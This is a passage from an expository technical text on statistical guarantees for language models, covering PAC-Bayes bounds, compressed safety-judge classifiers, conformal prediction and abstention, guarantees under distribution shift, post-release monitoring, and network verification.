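Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 14.3% for the held-out sample of 792, and Clopper and Pearson's method would give about 12%. With few examples, the bound from an 80-bit description is about 14 percentage points looser than one from fresh data, but with 300,567 examples the difference is less than one point.

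### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues first released their bounds for pretrained language models in December 2023 and describe them as the first non-vacuous ones. The bounds need a loss with a limited range, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, has no upper limit. The researchers therefore mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, so that no token could have a probability close to zero. Because neighbouring words are not independent, they also treated each document as one example.

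Researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, by adjusting only a short list of underlying numbers. According to the resulting bound, the compressed model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size had a much lower validation loss, 4.35 bits per token against 10.53, but its bound was vacuous.

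In July 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used tokens instead of documents as data points in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, because tokens are far more numerous. Their proof handles the dependence between tokens by considering each one given the text before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could allow much longer descriptions of the model, and they computed bounds for deployed models by first rounding the parameters to about two bits each. By these bounds, the rounded model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B.

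The larger model has the worse bound, probably because its description is longer. At two bits per parameter, the finite-class margin is roughly 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6 for the smaller one. Subtracting these margins from the bounds suggests that the larger model made fewer errors on the text itself. *Requential Coding* (2026) gets shorter descriptions from a compression method based on self-generated training data, and its bounds improve as models get larger for a fixed amount of data.

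The token-level bound covers only the contexts that occur in the sampled text, not new ones. It bounds how well the model would do if someone drew the next token again after each of those contexts. In its defence, Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different words can follow a given context, so a model cannot do well by memorising the ones it saw. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because almost any two measures of quality will correlate across a few models that all improve with size. The theorem is better suited to antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and use a model to decide which changes to make.

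Predicting the next token is also a different task from answering correctly. A model that perfectly imitated a collection of web pages would repeat their mistakes.

One of the 2023 experiments did bound the rate of wrong answers. Lotfi and colleagues adapted GPT-2 to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, and bounded its error rate at 35.3%. The bound was 71.7% when they started from random parameters instead of the pretrained model. On a second task, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, the bound for the pretrained model was 38.9%. That is better than a coin toss but worse than always answering "yes", which would be wrong about 30% of the time because about 70% of the sentences in that dataset are acceptable.

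Starting from a pretrained model helps because the description only has to cover the changes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this for models that learn from automatically checked answers, where the reward depends on the whole answer instead of the next token. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model fixed and bounds the effect of choosing a prompt. Even a prompt can take too many bits to describe for the bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prior that treats all prompts alike, a 100-token prompt takes about 1,560 bits, and the finite-class margin for 792 examples is 83 points. If a better prior reduced this to three bits per token, the margin would be 36 points.

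### Safety judges with 80-bit updates

Safety judges are a promising use for such bounds because developers often adapt a capable judge to new guidelines with little labelled data. Lamb and colleagues adapted two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Of the four datasets they used, Egida contains attempts to get harmful replies out of models, OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts, and Aegis and BeaverTails contain prompts with replies.

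LoRA, the standard method for such adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices. On BeaverTails, the LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. With 300,567 examples, even the shortest would have a finite-class margin of about 96 points. As this suggests, the LoRA bounds were all vacuous.

Lamb and colleagues' most compact method, LoRA-GT, builds on an existing technique in which a few trainable numbers control fixed, randomly generated changes to the model. In the smallest version for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, each of the 32 layers has one such number. After training, the method rounds each number to $-1$, 0 or 1 times a common scale. That takes two bits per layer plus 16 bits for the scale, or 80 bits in total. Storing a separate scale for every layer, as an earlier version did, would take 576 bits. The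 certificates also include a few bits for the random seed and the choice of settings.

The table gives ranges across the five judges. All the bounds have 95% confidence, and the test errors come from examples not used to compute the bounds.

| Dataset | Examples used | LoRA-GT bound | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
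| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, every bound was within two percentage points of the judge's test error. The size of the judge affected the bound much less than the size of the update did. The bound was 17.4% for the versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and 16.9% for the version with 8 billion.

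Lamb and colleagues also bounded the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). This score matters to developers who want to block a reply only when that probability is above a chosen threshold. LoRA-GT had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, dataset and measure.

Even the tightest bound can be too loose to be useful. On Egida, the LoRA-GT bounds on the Brier score range from 0.307 to 0.337. These are below 1, the worst possible score, but above the 0.25 that a judge would get by answering "50%" every time. The bounds therefore do not show that the judges are better than one that ignores its input.

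### The price in accuracy

Standard LoRA had the lowest test error for every judge on every dataset. Lamb and colleagues describe the increase in error from using LoRA-GT instead as generally slight. That is fair for BeaverTails, where the increase was 2.1 to 6.7 points, but on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard's error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the increase on BeaverTails came from training so few parameters, before any rounding.

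The best amount of compression depends on the number of examples. With two bits per number, LoRA-GT had the tightest average bounds on the two small datasets. On the two large ones, where each bit adds little to the margin, four bits did better because rounding to two bits caused more errors.

A developer who picks the setting with the tightest bound may miss a better judge. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, that rule chose an update with a test error of 20.4%, while choosing by a validation sample gave 16.8%. The difference is seven of the 196 test examples, so it could be noise, and the two rules' average test errors across the four datasets differed by less than a percentage point.

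### Is it better to hold some data back?

The worked example compared 792 training examples with 792 additional held-out ones, which is unfair if the developer has only 792 labels in total. Lamb and colleagues make the fairer comparison in an appendix. They set aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, trained on the rest and calculated a held-out bound. When they held back very little, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida. But the held-out bounds became tighter once they held back around 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds were always within three points of each other.

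Ten percent of the Egida training data is only 79 conversations, which many developers could reasonably give up, particularly since a held-out bound works for any model, including one with a standard LoRA update. The five LoRA judges made between 17 and 22 errors on Egida's 196 test examples. Lamb and colleagues reported the best of six LoRA settings on those examples, so a bound has to allow for that choice. The held-out formula then gives bounds of 16% to 19%, about half the LoRA-GT bounds. The developer would need those 196 extra labels, but would get a more accurate judge and a stronger guarantee.

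Adapting the judge may also be unnecessary. A judge used as released has no update to describe, so all 792 examples count as held out. If it got 30% of them wrong, its error bound would be about 34%, which is lower than any of the LoRA-GT bounds on Egida.

Complexity bounds have an advantage when every label is needed for training, or when a developer has already used all the data and can't get more. They also let the developer experiment extensively on the same examples. Recording which of 1,000 settings the developer chose takes ten bits, which raises the bound in the 792-example case by only about one point.

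Lamb and colleagues also argue that complexity bounds help explain why trained models work on new inputs, by connecting this to simplicity. When a tiny update fits 300,000 examples nearly as well as a large one, a complexity bound shows why that fit must carry over to new examples from the same source. A held-out bound cannot help explain this, because it gives two judges with the same held-out error the same guarantee, even if one update takes a thousand bits to encode and the other a million. The difference between the updates matters more to a theorist than to someone deciding which judge to deploy, because the two judges deserve equal trust.

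The explanation does not yet extend to the judges that work best. Bounds tighten as updates get shorter partly because the formula includes the length. The LoRA judges had the lowest test errors, even though their bounds were vacuous. They may have much shorter descriptions that nobody has found. Until someone finds such descriptions, the theory does not explain why these judges perform well on held-out data.

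### What must stay fixed

The description can be as short as 80 bits only because it leaves out the base model, which has billions of parameters. Leaving it out is valid if the base model is independent of the examples used for the certificate. If the base model was trained on those examples, a tiny update would appear to fit them very well, and the calculation would still produce a low bound, with no sign that the bound was invalid.

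Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their datasets being in the judges' training data, but this does not establish that they are absent. BeaverTails has been public since 2023, so Qwen3Guard, which dates from 2025, could have been trained on it. A developer using private, newly labelled conversations would have better reason to believe that the judge had not seen them. The bounds for LLaMA2 stay valid even if Meta trained it on the same text, because the description covers the entire model, but they need over a trillion tokens to be useful.

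The other condition is that later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. For a safety judge, that distribution includes the model whose replies it checks. The replies in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, so the bound of 16.9% applies to a judge monitoring Alpaca-7B on prompts like those in the dataset. The bound no longer applies if the developer switches to another model, rewrites the system prompt or changes how the model samples its words. It can also stop applying if attackers invent new kinds of prompt. Even when the bound applies, a judge that calls every reply safe could meet it, because if 10% of replies are unsafe, that judge is wrong only 10% of the time.

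After such a change, Lamb and colleagues recommend recalculating the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution, which takes one pass through the data if the update stays the same. But the judge would not have been trained on those examples, so the developer could use the held-out bound and ignore the description length.

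## Conformal prediction, and guarantees when the inputs change

The bounds so far can confirm, for example, that a model is wrong 16% of the time, but they don't change its answers, so users still receive the wrong ones. Conformal prediction changes the output by letting the system give several possible answers or decline to answer, so that it can meet an error limit the developer chose in advance. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) traces the method to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model and needs only a held-out sample, called the calibration set.

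### The 90th of 99 scores

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by giving each option a probability, and a developer has 99 questions with known answers. The developer wants the system to return a set of options that includes the right one 90% of the time.

1. For each of the 99 questions, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
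2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, the system returns every option whose score is at or below the cut-off, which here means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives four options 70%, 18%, 8% and 4%, the system returns the first two. If it gives one option 95%, the system returns only that one.

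To see why this works, add the score of the new question's right answer to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set includes the right answer when the rank is 90 or lower, and the chance of that is 90%. In general, with $n$ calibration examples and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses the same argument about ranks to prove that

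$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1}\in \hat C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $\hat C(X_{n+1})$ is the set returned for the new question and $Y_{n+1}$ is its right answer. With fewer than nine examples, the only way to guarantee 90% is to return every option.

The guarantee holds for bad models as well as good ones, but a bad model needs larger sets. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 questions was equally likely. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that this is a milder condition than i.i.d. sampling. For example, questions picked at random from a fixed pool without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Questions collected in January are not exchangeable with a question from June if the company launched a new product in between.

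### An average over questions and calibration sets

Coverage is the share of new questions for which the set includes the right answer. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one, which may contain unusually easy questions. The coverage for a particular calibration set will usually be between about 83% and 95% with 99 examples, and between about 88% and 92% with 999.

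The 90% is also an average over questions, so, like a benchmark score of 90%, it could combine 98% on routine questions with 58% on difficult ones. The developer can fix this by calibrating separately on each kind of question, but has to know the kinds in advance and label enough examples of each.

A simple way to turn sets into decisions is to answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose the system gives single answers to 50 of 100 questions and larger sets for the rest. If all ten misses fall among the 50 single answers, 20% of those answers are wrong.

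### Declining to answer

A developer can use the method from *Learn then Test* (2021) to limit the error rate among the answers that users see. The system gives each answer an uncertainty score and withholds the answer if the score is above a threshold. The developer lists possible thresholds from strictest to most permissive without looking at the calibration labels. For each threshold in turn, the developer counts how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. A threshold passes if this bound is below the limit. The developer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

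The developer can end up with a threshold that is too permissive only if the first too-permissive threshold on the list passes by luck. With 90% bounds, this happens at most 10% of the time, however long the list is. Certifying an error rate below 5% with this confidence requires the system to answer at least 45 calibration questions, even if it gets all of them right.

Some abstention is unavoidable when a model's error rate is above the limit. Suppose a model gets 168 of 1,000 questions wrong and the limit is 5%. Even if the system could tell exactly which answers were wrong, it would have to withhold about 124 of them, leaving 44 errors among 876 answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general rule. If the model's error rate on all questions is $\mu$ and the limit is $\alpha$, the system must decline at least

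$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured how often models have to abstain with real uncertainty scores. They asked models each question ten times and used the variation in meaning among the replies as the score. They then split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives average results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, for three models now several generations old. The last column is calculated from Kotte's formula.

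| Model | Error if it answers everything | Limit | Error among answers given | Share answered | Share answered with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 5% | 4.4% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 10% | 9.2% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 5% | 4.1% | 39% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 61% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13% | 73% |

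The average error stayed below the limit in each case, but Vicuna-13B answered only 13% of the questions. The last two columns differ mostly because the uncertainty score identifies wrong answers imperfectly. A better score would let the system answer more questions under the same limit.

With a limit of 5%, Vicuna-13B had no acceptable threshold in 86 of the 100 splits, and in the other 14 its error averaged 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts finding no threshold as a success. When a limit is barely attainable, the calibration sets that pass tend to be those that happen to show unusually low error. The theorem also covers a slightly different procedure from the one used in the experiments. Dong and Shinnou prove it for a fixed list of thresholds with a correction for the length of the list, but they ran the tests without that correction, and their printed algorithm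 does not stop at the first failure. The measured error rates are therefore better evidence here than the theorem.

### Dropping doubtful claims

A system that writes long answers can remove the claims it is least sure of instead of withholding the whole answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a conformal method for this on models that answer from a supplied reference text. One program splits each answer into separate claims, and another scores how well the reference supports each one.

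Suppose the claims in a calibration answer have scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one with 0.7 is false. The system keeps only claims that score above a cut-off, so the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim is 0.7. The developer finds this number for each of 99 calibration answers and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off for new answers. The probability that all the claims left in a new answer are true is then at least 90%.

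An answer with no claims left counts as true. Chen and colleagues found that strict limits often produced empty or nearly empty answers, so they also recorded how often any claims remained and whether they were enough to answer the question.

They then broke the exchangeability assumption on purpose. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers containing only true claims fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target but left far more answers empty. To use this fix, developers would have to know in advance how many false claims to expect.

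### When a fifth of the inputs are new

Suppose a model made errors on 10% of a large test, and 20% of the inputs it receives in use are of a kind not included in the test. The other 80% resemble the test, so they contribute $0.8\times 10\% = 8\%$ to the overall error rate. The new inputs contribute nothing if the model gets them all right and 20% if it gets them all wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

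Labelled examples of the new kind would narrow this range, but a longer test of the old kind would not, because the range's width comes entirely from the new inputs. If the model got 15 of 100 labelled new inputs wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on new inputs would be about 9% to 24%, and the overall range would shrink to roughly 10–13%.

Theorists have looked for bounds that do not require those labels. The best-known one comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2007 and 2010) and covers yes-or-no classification. Let $R_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the error rates of a model $h$ on the old and new data. Then

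$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ R_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

The distance $D$ is the largest difference that the change of data can make to how often two models in the same family disagree:

$$D=\max_{h_1,h_2}\Big|\Pr_{\text{old}}[h_1(x)\ne h_2(x)]-\Pr_{\text{new}}[h_1(x)\ne h_2(x)]\Big|.$$

The last term measures how well a single model can serve both sets of data, and is the lowest possible sum of a model's two error rates:

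$$\lambda=\min_{h}\big[R_{\text{old}}(h)+R_{\text{new}}(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves this minimum. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on the new data than on the old, and on the old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Evaluators can in principle estimate $D$ from unlabelled inputs, because it depends only on whether models agree. They cannot measure $\lambda$ without labels (correct answers) for the new data. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) calls $\lambda$ "non-estimable" without these labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that quantifying it usually requires at least some of them.

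Suppose a change in medical guidelines reverses the right answer to 30% of a hospital's yes-or-no questions, but staff go on asking the same questions. $D$ is zero because the inputs have not changed. But every model is wrong on each of the reversed questions either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%. A model's error rate could rise from 10% to 40%, and nobody could detect this from the questions alone.

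The measurable part can also make the bound vacuous. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that $D$ may be hard to estimate, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models. $D$ can also be very large for flexible networks. For example, one classifier could tell ImageNet pictures from ImageNot pictures 97% of the time. If the family includes two models that disagree exactly on the pictures this classifier labels as ImageNot, then $D$ is at least 0.94.

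### Reweighting the calibration examples

The bound is this loose because it allows for almost any change. Developers who know how the inputs have changed can get a tighter guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are routine and 20% are difficult, while in the office 40% are routine and 60% are difficult. Routine questions are half as common in the office as in the calibration set, and difficult ones are three times as common, so the developer gives them weights of 0.5 and 3. The developer then sets the cut-off at the score where the examples at or below it hold 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new question.

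Tibshirani and colleagues published the theorem behind this method in 2019, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it. The theorem assumes that the right answer to an input stays the same, so it would not cover the change in guidelines. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use could have appeared in the calibration set. In the 8–28% example, a fifth of the inputs have no overlap, so there are no calibration examples of that kind to give more weight to.

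Reweighting also makes the calibration set less informative. The effective sample size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. With 80 routine questions weighted 0.5 and 20 difficult questions weighted 3, it is $100^2/200 = 50$, so the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 50 unweighted ones.

The theorem also assumes the weights are known. This is reasonable for two categories of question, but nobody knows how much more common a particular prompt is in one setting than in another. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, say that in practice the weights are estimated, and they describe this case as an open problem. They prove bounds for it, but the bounds depend on how wrong the estimated weights are and on how much the right answers have changed.

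Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated weights for text in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They turned each question into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a question a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 75/25, or 3. They also limited the weight of the new question, because a very large weight would force the system to return every option.

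They tested 16 open models, which are now old, on MMLU questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several models fell below it on more than half. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and made large shortfalls less common, but it also made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

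Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most on the pairs where it had been lowest. But any method that enlarged the sets would produce some of this pattern, since a pair already at 98% has little room to improve. A comparison with sets enlarged by the same amount without reweighting would test the claim better. Their theorem allows coverage to fall short by an amount that depends on how the scores differ between the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires correct answers for the new subject.

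A developer who knows the kinds of question but not their future mix can instead set a separate threshold for each kind. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by shifting the mix towards harder questions. A single threshold for all questions broke its error limit in 31–39% of trials, whereas separate thresholds kept errors at or near the limit. Separate thresholds also led to more abstention. In another comparison, the share of questions answered fell from 85% with one threshold to 48% with separate thresholds by subject and difficulty. This approach needs no weights, but it still assumes that difficult questions in use are like those in the calibration set.

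### Setting a limit on the shift

Distributionally robust methods guarantee coverage for every distribution within a stated distance of the original, so the developer needs to know only how much the inputs will change, not how. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives this guarantee for a family of distances that includes total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most 5%, coverage can fall by at most five percentage points, so the developer can calibrate for 95% to guarantee 90%. With 99 examples, the cut-off becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

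If a fifth of the inputs may be new, the total variation distance may be 20%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage would then mean calibrating for 110%, which is impossible, so the system would have to return every option. The method is therefore useful only for small shifts, and the developer has to justify the assumed limit on the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a distance large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. But this distance accounts only for error in estimating a fixed distribution from a sample and doesn't cover later changes in the distribution.

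A limit is easier to justify when the developer controls the change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studied changes to a model's settings while the questions stayed the same. It used 12 combinations of settings, from three number formats for storing the model's parameters and four temperatures. It tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a compact four-bit format and a temperature of 0.5. Calibrating with the same settings gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating with one of the other 11 combinations gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

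The temperature can have this effect without changing which option the model ranks first, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is choosing between two options and gives the right one a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1, but less than 2% at a temperature of 0.5. A cut-off that keeps every option above 10% would include the right answer at a temperature of 1 and drop it at 0.5.

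As one remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser describe calibrating separately for every combination and using the largest of the 12 cut-offs. The guarantee then holds for any of the 12, but the sets are larger. This works because the developer can list every change in advance, which nobody can do for the questions users will ask.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal methods assume almost nothing about how the inputs change, but they need to know whether each answer was right. Let $c_t$ be the confidence the system requires before answering question $t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if it gives a wrong answer and 0 if it is right or declines. After each question, the system sets

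$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

With a limit $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each wrong answer raises the required confidence by 0.009, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.001. If errors become more common, the system soon becomes more cautious.

Over $T$ questions, the required confidence changes by $\gamma$ times the number of errors above $\alpha T$. It cannot rise much above 1, because the system would then decline everything and make no errors. The share of questions with a wrong answer is therefore at most about

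$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\gamma T}.$$

That is 20% after 1,000 questions and 11% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an attacker chooses, but it allows a very high error rate in any one week. It also counts declined questions in the total, so a system that declines half of its questions can meet a 10% limit while 20% of its answers are wrong.

Tests on language models have had mixed results. Kotte reports that an adaptive rule reduced violations of the error limit from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. When the calibration and test data came from different datasets, both a fixed threshold and the adaptive rule exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 cases, whatever the step size. The rule printed in the paper has its sign reversed, which makes the system more likely to answer after an error. If the experiments used that version, they are weak evidence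 about adaptive methods in general.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared several methods on 16 streams of medical and mathematical questions, in an order meant to make the methods fail. The table shows four of the methods, with ten runs per stream.

| Method | Streams where it broke its limit in any run | Streams where it answered nothing | Average final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
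| Learn Then Test | 4 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Adaptive conformal | 15 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 16.0% |

The paper's proposed method never exceeded its limit, but it answered questions in only seven of the streams. Learn Then Test answered questions in six streams and exceeded its limit in four of them. The adaptive method always answered and nearly always exceeded its limit, which can happen on a hostile stream when a method has only a long-run guarantee.

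In these tests, a program could check each answer immediately, but the right answer to a medical question may take months to emerge. A fallible judge could assess answers sooner, but the method would then limit only the errors that the judge detects.

### What monitoring adds

After release, the developer can draw a random sample of the inputs that users send, which nobody can do before release. In the 8–28% example, suppose people check a random sample of 500 real answers and find 70 wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is then about 17%, with 95% confidence. The developer does not need to know which inputs are new, how common they are or how far the distribution has moved. The sample must be random, because the answers that users complain about are not typical. The bound applies only to the period and the version of the system that the sample came from.

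Checking answers takes a lot of work, so developers also look for signs of change that they can detect without knowing the correct answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for doing this on small models that choose from a list of options. One of the simplest compares how often the model picks each option in the latest 50 decisions with how often it did before. If a program that sorts news normally labels a quarter of articles as sport and suddenly labels 60% that way, the mix of articles has probably changed. This test caught 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct, including changes missed by methods based on the model's confidence or the meaning of the text. It would miss the change in medical guidelines, because the model would keep giving the same answers to the same questions.

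An alarm also does not reveal the new error rate. Saeed and colleagues had their system use a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs and after alarms, but this made little difference. The choice of uncertainty score mattered more. They set a limit of 10% and ran 27 tests under shift. Thresholds set by Learn Then Test exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 tests when the score combined several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when the score was the model's highest probability. Answering only when a conformal set contained one option exceeded it in 9 to 14. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from the calibration data, so these counts are evidence only about the shifts they tried.

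Regular checks raise the risk of error, because every new 95% bound is another chance to be wrong. Anytime-valid methods keep the chance that any of these bounds is wrong below 5%, however often the developer checks. Kotte tested such a monitor, giving it the correct answer to every question. It approved none of the 16 transfers between datasets, but it let the system answer 65–97% of questions on streams where the limit was attainable.

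Monitoring can therefore provide a valid bound for the real inputs and show when an old bound no longer applies, but only after some errors have reached users. If a system answers 10,000 questions a week and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a weekly check comes after about 1,000 extra wrong answers. This may be acceptable for a program that sorts support tickets, because staff can move a misplaced ticket. If a single failure would be a disaster, the developer needs the evidence before release.

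## Proofs about particular inputs and outputs

A low average error rate does not rule out a disaster on one particular input. Some researchers therefore try to prove stronger claims about narrower targets, such as every input in a defined set, the likely responses to one prompt, or a single answer. These proofs do not need a random sample of users' questions, so they still hold when people start asking different things. They do need a precise specification, which limits their use.

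### Every input in a set

Network verification tries to prove that every input in a given set produces an output with a given property. The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Suppose a tiny network takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1, calculates $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and adds the results. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each intermediate number is between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but does not prove the claim, because the method does not account for the fact that the two intermediate numbers are never both positive.

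We can prove the bound by splitting the set into two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second number is 0, and if $x$ is negative, the first number is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.5.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sound but incomplete verifiers, which never approve a false claim but may fail to prove a true one, from complete verifiers, which can in principle always determine whether a claim is true. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because each unit that switches between zero and a positive value, like the two above, can double the number of cases. Thirty such units can produce about a billion cases.

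Some proofs cover inputs of any length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* applied such proofs to small trained blocks that answer yes-or-no questions about two people by following a chain of statements. All 23 blocks that had learned the task passed. One of the five that had not learned it was right on all 3,000 random test cases when it could run until it settled. In use, however, the answer is taken from an earlier step, where this block was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proof procedure rejected the block for taking too long, which the random test could not detect because it let the block run until it settled.

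### A radius around a picture

Large networks are hard to analyse unit by unit. Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing how the system answers. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and noisy copies receive the winning class with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

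$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winning class. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function from the ImageNet experiments.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on $p$ is about 98.3%, and

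$$r = 0.25\times 2.12 = 0.53.$$

With 95% confidence, "cat" is the winning class for every picture within 0.53 of the original. The theorem holds because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily. If the classifier assigns 98.3% of one picture's noisy copies to a class, it must assign more than half of the noisy copies of any picture less than 0.53 away to the same class.

This covers infinitely many pictures, including any that an attacker designs, but they are all very similar. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. If a distance of 0.53 is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value changes by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. More noise would give a larger radius for the same $p$, but would also make the copies harder to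 classify.

### Small edits that change the meaning

For text, the set might contain every sentence made by swapping words for listed alternatives. With five choices for each of 20 words, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, versions. Nobody can test them all one by one, but a verifier that tracks ranges of values through the network may be able to check them all at once.

The user wants the same answer whenever the meaning is the same, but word swaps and distances don't reliably track meaning. "Is this drug safe with alcohol?" and "Is this drug safe without alcohol?" differ by one word. If the drug is dangerous only with alcohol, a proof that the model gives both questions the same answer shows that it gets one of them wrong. The two versions of the question about Sam's pens share only a few words but have the same answer. A proof over a larger set of inputs would cover more paraphrases,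 but also more sentences that mean something else.

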